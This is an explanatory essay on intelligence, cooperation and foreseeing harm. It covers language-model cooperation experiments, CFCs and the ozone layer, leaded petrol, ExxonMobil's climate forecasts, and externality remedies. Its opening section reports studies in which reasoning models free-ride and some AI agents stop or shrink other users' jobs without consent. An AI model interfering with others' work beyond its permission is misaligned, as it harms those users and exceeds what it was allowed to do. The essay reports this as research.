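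OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time, but its reasoning version did so only twice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, contributing in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it. Models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the most informative comparison uses a single model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through five or six steps before deciding, it cooperated about 60% less.

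o1 did badly over ten rounds, even if its answer to the question about one round with strangers was right. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. Among the students in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the higher scorers learned to cooperate and earned more. However, the students knew that their game was likely to continue, while the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain.

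In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in every round, for 15 rounds. The players could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. If every player contributed everything, each would finish a round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributed, each would finish with 40. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, defined as giving five tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 on average and free-rode 69% of the time.

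Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more as the researchers raised its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, and the players in it earned less than those at the lower settings. Still, this increase and the small change in Claude suggest that longer reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish. Training may explain some of the difference. Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming problems with correct answers, so such a model may treat the game as another of these problems and look for the largest payoff.

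Li and Shirado compare their results with the theory that people are generous on impulse and selfish on reflection. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and supported that theory. But a later analysis found no discernible effect after excluding one type of experiment, so it is unclear whether people and these models share this pattern.

### Agents with different users

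The models in those two studies are now far behind the best ones, but newer models still have trouble when they share resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models as agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The agents could message one another.

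Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents completed work worth 30% of the best achievable total. A single Opus 5 agent acting for all the users reached 64%. Both arrangements used the same model, so a lack of intelligence can't explain the difference.

Many agents held back. With the model Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times a session, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet sessions with such interference usually produced more valuable work than sessions of the same scenario without it, so the agents that avoided interfering did not necessarily serve the group best.

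In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients by moving routine patients to other slots. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of urgent patients. When they failed, they often booked the urgent patient on a later day to avoid displacing anybody. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These clearer priorities raised the teams' success rate to 95.3% without any increase in the model's intelligence. A single agent without the instructions succeeded for 84.3%.

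Agents can also fail together without any conflict between their users. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. When they all acted on the same evidence that the larger service worked, they all chose it and completed six of a possible eight jobs. If each agent had chosen it with 81% probability, they would have completed about 7.3 on average. A group of very intelligent agents that think alike may need a rule for dividing the work more than it needs greater intelligence.

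Companies that build these models do not assume that more capable models behave better. They also run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

### People outside the game

In most of these experiments, everyone who can lose can also make a move, so a student who defects risks retaliation from their partner. But a child who breathes soot downwind of a factory can't do anything to the owner.

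Suppose we add a stranger to the prisoner's dilemma who loses 60 points whenever both players cooperate. The players' own payoffs stay the same, so they have just as much reason to cooperate. Each round of cooperation gives them 46 more points in total than mutual defection would, which is less than the stranger loses. The students who were best at sustaining cooperation would do her the most harm, unless they cared about her. Two factory owners who help each other hide their emissions from an inspector are in the same situation.

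The best evidence that intelligent people might care comes from Elinder and Erixson, who studied records on 1.2 million people in Sweden. Those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to give to charity, vote and have an eco-friendly car. The relationships were strong and held when the economists compared twins, so family background can't fully explain them. People with higher ability also scored higher on a survey measure of altruism.

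These results are more relevant to pollution than the prisoner's dilemma is, because people who receive charity usually can't repay the donor. But donors decide how much to give and can stop when it becomes expensive. The engineer with the dirty engine would have to give up a large bonus, and someone who donates to charity every month might still take it. Owning a cleaner car also doesn't show how far a person drives.

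Intelligence seems to help people see what they can gain from lasting cooperation, and in Sweden at least, more intelligent people tend to be more generous to strangers. Reasoning ability has not reliably helped language models identify the gains from lasting cooperation, and their conduct depends heavily on how people train and instruct them. A city that hired its engineers by test score might get somewhat more generous engineers, but it would be unwise to drop the charge on soot.

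## Whether harms can be foreseen

A city can tax soot only because people know that soot is harmful. The engineer in the earlier example knew roughly how many deaths her engine would cause. Most inventors know far less about the harm their inventions will cause, and neither kindness nor a well-designed tax will prevent a harm that nobody has thought of. Whether more intelligent inventors would foresee more of these harms depends on why people miss them now.

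### Merton on unexpected consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. The most obvious is ignorance, which Merton pointed out is often sensible because time and effort are scarce. A chemist who investigated every possible effect of a new refrigerant would never have time to make it. Another reason is error, as when people assume that a method that worked last time will work again in different conditions.

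People may also miss harms because they don't look for them. Merton wrote of the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants an immediate result so badly that they don't consider later ones. Basic values can have the same effect, since someone who acts out of duty may not ask what will follow. Merton's example, taken from the sociologist Max Weber, was that Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally for religious reasons became rich, and their wealth then undermined their frugality.

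Merton's last reason is that making a prediction public can keep it from coming true. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. Merton thought this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described.

Greater intelligence should reduce ignorance and error. It helps less when people don't look for harms. An engineer rushing to earn a bonus may be able to forecast soot pollution but never do the calculation. A prediction can be useful even if it prevents itself from coming true. If scientists warn of a disaster and governments prevent it, the warning will seem mistaken afterwards, so we can't judge foresight by counting how many warnings came true.

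### The Collingridge dilemma

People also need to know about a technology's harms early enough to act. The British historian of science David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology, quotes the best-known version in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people see the need, change has become slow, difficult and expensive.

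Collingridge wanted people to respond to this dilemma by favoring decisions whose mistakes they could easily detect and reverse. He did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against the experience of the decades since and finds that it is real but does not always prevent society from controlling risks. New technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. The designer of a new kind of furnace, for example, can work out beforehand what it will emit, because the chemical elements stay the same. Most of industrial democracies' successes in controlling technological risks have involved harms of this kind, though they usually put the polluting machines into use first and cleaned them up later.

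The hardest cases were those where scientists discovered a new way for a familiar substance to do harm. In the 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit showed how sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. In the 1960s Rachel Carson warned that pesticides build up in animals' fat. Companies were already selling cars and pesticides in huge quantities, so the discoveries led to long disputes about the science and the remedy.

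Other effects depend on how people respond to an invention. The article's example is smartphones, which have affected road safety and adolescents' social lives. An engineer in 2000 could have known everything about the physics of a smartphone without knowing that people would read messages while driving.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Some forecasts fail even when people understand the mechanism well. In the weather, for example, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If an error starts at size δ₀ and grows exponentially at rate λ, its size after time t is δ₀·exp(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept. Solving for that time gives the prediction horizon:

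T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A larger λ means faster growth, and the error doubles every ln(2)/λ.

Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.1°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2°C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000, and would extend the forecast to about 30 days. To forecast the temperature a year ahead, the measurements would have to be more than 10⁵³ times more accurate.

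The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds can double within hours. Intelligent people can build better instruments and models, but they can't slow the growth of errors just by thinking harder. This is why Amodei counted complexity among the limits on what intelligence can achieve.

But the formula applies to details, and averages can be predictable even when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 12 July next year, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. The day's weather depends on tiny differences in the air, while the seasonal average depends mostly on the amount of sunlight.

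The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used an average of this kind in 1896. He calculated by hand that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5°C to 6°C. Scientists now think about 3°C is most likely. His estimate was too high, but he had the right direction and roughly the right size, decades before there were computers or reliable five-day weather forecasts.

Arrhenius expected the warming to take thousands of years because he assumed that coal burning would continue at about the rate of the 1890s. Carbon dioxide has already risen by almost half since then. He also thought a warmer climate would be pleasant, especially in cold countries. He had predicted the physical effect, but to foresee a harm, a person also has to predict how much people will use the technology and what the effect will do to them, and he got both of these wrong.

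### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

The history of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, shows most of these difficulties. Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had earlier put lead in petrol, and his colleagues found a substitute among the CFCs, compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Midgley showed the new gas to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

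The demonstration was honest, since CFCs hardly react with anything and so are neither flammable nor very poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and by 1974 they were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common kinds.

Gases that hardly react also last a very long time. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock sailed from Britain to Antarctica with a sensitive detector and found a CFC in the air along the whole route. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that these gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

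A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gases would end up. They worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the Earth's ozone, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. It then loses that oxygen atom in another reaction and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The loss matters because ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

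The United States and a few other countries stopped most use of CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s. But researchers then lowered their forecasts of ozone loss. In 1984 a panel of the US National Research Council estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy only 2% to 4% of the world's ozone.

In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. They could see the change because the station had measured ozone since the 1950s, before anyone had reason to worry about refrigerants. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors.

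The forecasters had left out a reaction that takes place in clouds over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that winds circling the continent trap extremely cold air, in which these clouds form high in the stratosphere. The cloud particles enable chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone much faster. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger but did not foresee where ozone loss would be worst or how quickly it would happen.

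Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still collecting the measurements that confirmed that chlorine was causing the ozone loss. They agreed at first only to halve the use of the main CFCs, and later agreed to end it. Every country eventually joined. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of the substances that damage ozone.

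The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, which draws on the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stay the same. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

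The ozone hole varies a great deal from year to year, so, as with temperature, the long-term trend is easier to predict than a particular year. The 2025 hole was unusually mild, ranking as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 in WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds, and one of the scientists involved estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

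### Surprises in the repair

The effort to repair the ozone layer had a side effect of its own. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol in Kigali in 2016 to reduce HFCs too.

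The treaty also depended on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Governments exempted ozone-destroying chemicals used as feedstocks, or ingredients for making other chemicals. Experts in the 1990s estimated that only 0.5% of these feedstocks would leak, and expected factories to use less of them. But in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically leaks, and report that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They calculate that if leakage continues at this rate, the combined level of chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to its 1980 value in 2073 instead of 2066.

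Factories use some of these feedstocks to make the gases that replaced CFCs. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Luke Western, one of the researchers, compares this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels. His colleague Susan Solomon, who helped explain the ozone hole in the 1980s, told MIT that the feedstocks are "a bug in the system".

The treaty was still worthwhile, because a delay of seven years is much better than an ozone layer that keeps getting thinner. But the experts who made the 0.5% estimate misjudged both the leaks and how much industry would grow, even though they were working on a problem that everybody already took seriously.

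### What greater intelligence could have known in 1930

An extremely intelligent chemist in 1930 would have had more relevant research to draw on than we might expect. Physicists had known about the ozone layer since 1913, and in 1930 Sydney Chapman published a theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone. Chemists knew that CFCs were very stable, since that was their selling point. In 1934, the British chemist Ronald Norrish and a colleague published experiments on how chlorine breaks down ozone in light.

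Someone who put these facts together could have asked whether the gas would rise to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. Lovelock had found CFCs over the open ocean, and his remark shows that even he did not ask this. Greater intelligence might have helped a lot here. The necessary ideas already existed but no one had connected them, as with some of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026.

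However, the chemist would not have forecast the ozone hole by reasoning alone. In 1930 nobody had measured how quickly ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart or how air moves between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and nobody had studied chlorine on the surface of polar clouds. Nor did anyone know that spray cans would become a major use of CFCs. The chemist would have had a good hypothesis and a list of experiments, some of which needed instruments that did not exist.

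A hypothesis could still have been useful. If General Motors had paid for a few of those experiments in the 1930s, people might have looked for another refrigerant before an industry grew up around CFCs. But the company would have had to pick this worry from hundreds of others, most of them groundless. The existing refrigerants were also visibly killing people, so delaying the new gas would have led to more deaths.

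### Correcting errors instead of foreseeing them

Optimists can fairly reply that progress has never required perfect foresight. Deutsch expects every solution to create new problems, and thinks people survive by noticing their mistakes and correcting them. The response to ozone depletion is among the best evidence for this view. Midgley did not foresee the harm from CFCs, but other people discovered it, agreed on a treaty and replaced the gases. When some of the replacements, HFCs, turned out to be a problem, they amended the treaty.

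Tomlinson and colleagues take a similar position on clean energy and artificial intelligence. They warn that people can predict only some of the harms from new technology, but still want people to develop it vigorously because existing technology is already doing so much damage. They ask for more research on preventing harm at the same time.

People can correct an error only if somebody notices the harm, and noticing it depends on instruments that may seem useless for years. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again.

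The monitoring network is now shrinking. The World Meteorological Organization warns that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on how to run them. The members also could not explain why the emissions that countries report for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, differ from the amount scientists observe in the air.

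People must also correct a harm quickly relative to how fast it grows. Suppose companies make a harmful gas and their output grows by 10% a year. The total they have ever made then doubles about every seven years, so discovering the problem 14 years late leaves nearly four times as much gas to deal with. Even imperfect foresight can help, because a vague suspicion can lead people to discover the problem sooner.

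How long a pollutant lasts matters just as much, because it affects how quickly people can correct a mistake. Rain removes most soot from the air within a week or two, so a city that stops making soot soon has cleaner air. CFC-12 has an average lifetime of about 100 years. If everyone stopped releasing it today, about 61% (exp(−50/100)) of the CFC-12 now in the air would remain in 50 years. Some of the carbon dioxide that people emit will stay in the air for thousands of years unless somebody removes it.

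For this reason, *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the usual pattern of polluting first and cleaning up later succeeds only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. With ozone, people were partly lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his prize lecture that industry might have chosen compounds of bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. He thought a catastrophic ozone hole could then have formed everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause.

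Engineers in nuclear power and aviation prepare for accidents they can't predict in detail by adding layers of protection, so that one failure does not become a disaster. If three safety systems each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in a million. But a single cause can defeat several layers, as when the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima flooded most of the backup generators. Adding layers is also easier with a few hundred reactors than with a gas in millions of kitchens.

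### What AI has changed

Artificial intelligence has greatly improved some forecasts. AI weather models now match or beat the best traditional ones on many measures, and they run in minutes. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned the usual view that detailed forecasts are impossible beyond about two weeks. They adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which cut its average error at ten days by 86% and kept its forecasts useful for more than 30 days.

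Vonich and Hakim found these adjustments by using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do. Tobias Selz and George Craig had earlier tested Pangu-Weather, another AI model, and found that it did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Even if the horizon is 30 days, the weather beyond it can't be forecast.

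Harms without precedent are a more serious difficulty, because AI weather models learn from past weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of tropical cyclones. They trained a model on records with all the strong storms removed, then tested it on the strongest ones. It did about as well as usual on ordinary weather but could not forecast those storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. This fits the history of pollution, in which people have been much better at predicting familiar kinds of harm than new ones.

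Language models can also forecast political and economic events. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best human forecasters were still ahead of models on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of such forecasts, but projected that models would catch up around November 2026. However, someone has to write the questions for a test like this, and in 1930 nobody thought to ask how CFCs would affect the ozone layer.

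AI may help most by making such questions easy to ask. A company could have a model search the scientific literature for every way a new chemical might do harm, connecting findings from more fields than any one chemist knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 new chemicals are dangerous in some unexpected way. A model that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 dangerous chemicals and 4,995 harmless ones. Laboratories would still have to test the flagged chemicals, because fewer than one in fifty would be dangerous. But they would test about 5,000 chemicals instead of 100,000, and would miss only ten of the dangerous ones.

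Simulation can already give warnings early enough to be useful, even without AI. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, a 2025 study, estimates how a growing space industry would affect the ozone layer. Rockets release soot, and some release chlorine. With ambitious growth in launches, ozone over most of the world would be about 0.29% lower, roughly what the ozone layer has been regaining each decade. With slower growth, the estimated loss is 0.17%, and the range of uncertainty includes no loss.

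The researchers could do this because Molina, Rowland and others had already worked out how chlorine destroys ozone. Their warning has also come while companies are still designing many of the rockets and choosing the fuels, so changes should be cheaper now than once there are thousands of launches a year. The launch companies and their regulators have some knowledge of the harm and some chance to act on it, a combination Collingridge thought was rare.

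## Whether those who know of a harm have reason to stop it

A rocket company that switches to a cleaner fuel pays the full cost, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit. Its managers may fully understand the harm to the ozone layer and still have little reason to switch. The problem is clearest with countries, because no world government can make them act.

### A cut worth 200 that nobody makes

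Suppose the world has 100 equal countries. Each can cut its pollution by one unit at a cost of 50, and because the pollution spreads everywhere, the cut benefits every country by 2. The cut is worth 200 to the world, but the country that pays for it gets back only 2, so it loses 48. A selfish country that knows all this will not reduce its pollution.

If all 100 countries cut one unit, each pays 50 and receives 200, a gain of 150. But if one country refuses while the other 99 cut, it pays nothing and receives 198, which economists call free-riding. Whatever the others do, a country is 48 better off if it doesn't cut, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players.

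Knowing the damage more exactly does not help by itself. If scientists discover that pollution is twice as harmful as they thought, the cut is worth 400 to the world but only 4 to the country that pays 50 for it. Pollution would have to be more than 25 times as harmful before a selfish country acted alone.

Real countries differ in size, which helps a little. A country that suffers 30% of the world's damage would get 60 of the 200, so it would make the cut out of self-interest. Small countries can also act as a group. If 26 of them agree to cut together, each pays 50 and receives 52. Nobody has much reason to leave, because the remaining 25 would only break even and might give up. In a group of 60, each member gains 70, but a member that leaves gains 118 if the others keep cutting. A small agreement may therefore last longer than a large one, though it achieves much less.

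Countries also don't have to be entirely selfish. One that valued a gain to foreigners at a quarter of the same gain to its own citizens would value the cut at 51.5 and make it. Persson and Savulescu's hope for more altruistic people seems fairly modest in this case, since people would not have to care about strangers as much as about themselves.

### Three ways intelligence can help

If inventors make a clean power station cheaper to build and run than a dirty one, even a selfish country will choose it. Lower costs help much less with machines that only take carbon dioxide out of the air, because their owner can always save money by switching them off. Even if the cost of removing one unit fell from 50 to 5, a country would still get back only 2. Noah Gordon raises this problem in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), noting that recent climate models project carbon removal to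 grow about a thousandfold within two or three decades, although nobody makes money by deploying it.

Lawmakers can design a rule that charges each country for the pollution it doesn't cut. In the example, any charge above 48 per unit is enough to make a country prefer cutting. With a charge of 49, a country that keeps polluting pays 49 and misses the benefit of 2, a total loss of 51, so it prefers to spend 50 on the cut. Every country would gain from such a rule, but someone has to be able to collect the charge.

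Engineers can make agreements easier to verify. Suppose the countries agree to cut and to fine any cheat 100. Cheating saves 48, so the fine deters a selfish country only if inspectors catch more than 48% of cheats. If satellites raised the chance of catching a cheat from 30% to 60%, the same agreement could work.

People who profit from a harm can use their intelligence to hide what they emit or to persuade others that no rule is needed.

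### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking, the uneven explosion of fuel in the cylinder, limited engines' power and efficiency. People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous.

Kovarik's history of the additive, *ETHYL* (2005), describes how scientists from MIT, Harvard and Yale warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering, about it. Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that he and his colleagues had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. The product went on sale in February 1923. A month later, Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year.

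In October 1924, workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became violent and snatched at imaginary insects. Five died within a week. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, a company spokesman told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". Midgley poured the additive over his hands at a press conference and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

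The companies defended lead at a government conference in May 1925 by arguing that nothing else would work. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and an expert on industrial poisons, told Kettering that thousands of things would be better. Researchers in his own laboratory knew of several. Petrol with 10% to 20% alcohol resisted knock just as well, and according to a Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference, two dozen other industrial countries used alcohol this way. In a 1922 paper that Kettering approved, Midgley had listed both alcohol and benzene as remedies for knock. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the companies' claim that there was no alternative was still false. Lead was cheap, at about a penny a gallon, and General Motors expected to make more money from it.

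A committee of six medical experts then had about seven months to study the question. They found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might be harmful and said that the research must continue. The lead industry paid for the research that followed. For about 40 years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, a university professor who was also the medical director of Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural and did no harm below a certain threshold, which he put at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children.

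The scientists who overturned this view came from other fields. Clair Patterson, a geochemist trying to measure the age of the Earth, kept finding his samples contaminated with lead from the surroundings. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman measured lead in the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren and found that those with more did worse at school. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and an investigation cleared him.

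Carmakers' interests changed before the argument about health was over. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less of several other pollutants. General Motors wanted to meet the standard with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to start reducing lead in fuel. Ethyl sued and won, but in 1976 a higher panel of judges ruled that the agency could act without proof of actual harm. The average gallon of fuel contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and the limit from 1986 was 0.1 grams. The average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

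Other countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) announcement that the campaign to end its use had succeeded. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that childhood lead exposure lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. They used blood tests from 1976 onwards and estimated earlier lead levels from sales of leaded petrol. Their total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, but petrol was the main one during most of the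 period. Optimists who count on human intelligence to repair the damage from inventions have to allow for the fact that leaded petrol, itself an invention, reduced that intelligence.

Ignorance explains part of this history, because nobody in 1925 could have calculated those losses. But the committee had asked for the research that would have revealed them, and the companies that paid for research had little reason to want the answer. Kovarik acknowledges that critics have called his interpretation distorted, and other historians have treated lead as necessary to developing the modern car. His evidence about the alternatives to lead is still strong, because much of it comes from the companies' own papers.

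Leaded petrol was also an easier problem than climate change. The lead mostly harmed people in the country that burned it, so even a selfish government had good reason to ban it, whether or not other countries did. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings were more than ten times the cost of switching.

### What ExxonMobil knew

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the oil company's forecasts with what happened. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific articles by company scientists and found 16 projections of global temperature, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had helped to model 12 of these and had reported the other four from outside research.

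Between 63% and 83% of the projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on how the researchers counted them and whether they allowed for differences between expected and actual carbon dioxide levels. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for those of independent scientists. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which gives a perfect forecast 100% and a forecast no better than assuming no warming zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, and independent models averaged 69%. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

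In public, however, the company questioned climate projections. A 1988 internal memo proposed that it "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. In 1982 the company's own scientists had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

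Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard. But the documents and temperature records are public, so anyone who doubts the comparison can repeat it. A more important qualification is that the company's scientists published many of these projections in journals. ExxonMobil had no secret knowledge of the climate and knew about as much as everyone else in the field.

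Free-riding helps explain why the company kept selling oil. If it had stopped, customers would have bought most of that oil from its competitors. But free-riding does not explain why its executives disputed the science, since they could have sold oil and told the truth. Doubt about the science was useful to the company if it delayed a charge on carbon. The company's climate research was good enough for its managers to estimate how much they might lose from such a charge, so better forecasts may even have given them more reason to oppose it.

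### Charges and bargains

Economists have known a remedy for externalities for a century. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. The factory owner in the earlier example saves $100,000 a year by venting fumes that cost each of the town's 1,000 households $300. The other 999 households lose a total of $299,700, so the tax would be $299,700 a year. The owner would stop, because the tax is about three times what he saves. An owner who saved $500,000 by venting would pay the tax and carry on, and the town could use the money to compensate his neighbours in full.

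Under a tax like this, exact knowledge of the damage becomes useful. A charge of 49 is enough to get the 100 countries to make the cuts that cost 50, but a country whose next cut costs 120 would still refuse to make it, even though that cut is worth 200 to the world. The country would make the cut if the charge were 198, which equals the harm done to the other 99 countries. Pigou warned that the governments setting such taxes were open to ignorance, pressure from interest groups and corruption.

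Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could sometimes solve the problem without a tax. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the owner must buy their permission to vent, which would cost him far more than he saves. If the owner has a right to vent, the neighbours could pay him $150 each to stop, or $149,850 in total. He would accept, because venting is worth only $99,700 to him after subtracting the harm to his own household. The air ends up clean either way, but each neighbour is $150 poorer in the second case.

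For this to work, the law must make clear who has which right, people must know what the fumes cost them, courts must enforce the bargain, and bargaining must be cheap. The households and the owner can gain $200,000 between them, so a deal isn't worth making if it costs more than about $200 per household to arrange. Households may also free-ride again. The owner would accept as long as 665 households paid their $150, so up to 334 could keep their money and still breathe clean air, but the deal fails if more than that try to.

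Coase himself thought bargaining would often be too expensive when smoke affected many people, and that government regulation might then do better. Bargaining over climate change is harder still, because most of the people it will harm have not been born and cannot make an offer.

### Communities that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that people sometimes protect shared resources without the government action Pigou relied on or the private bargains Coase favoured. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases of communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some of them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule prevented overgrazing,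 and neighbours could easily check who was obeying it.

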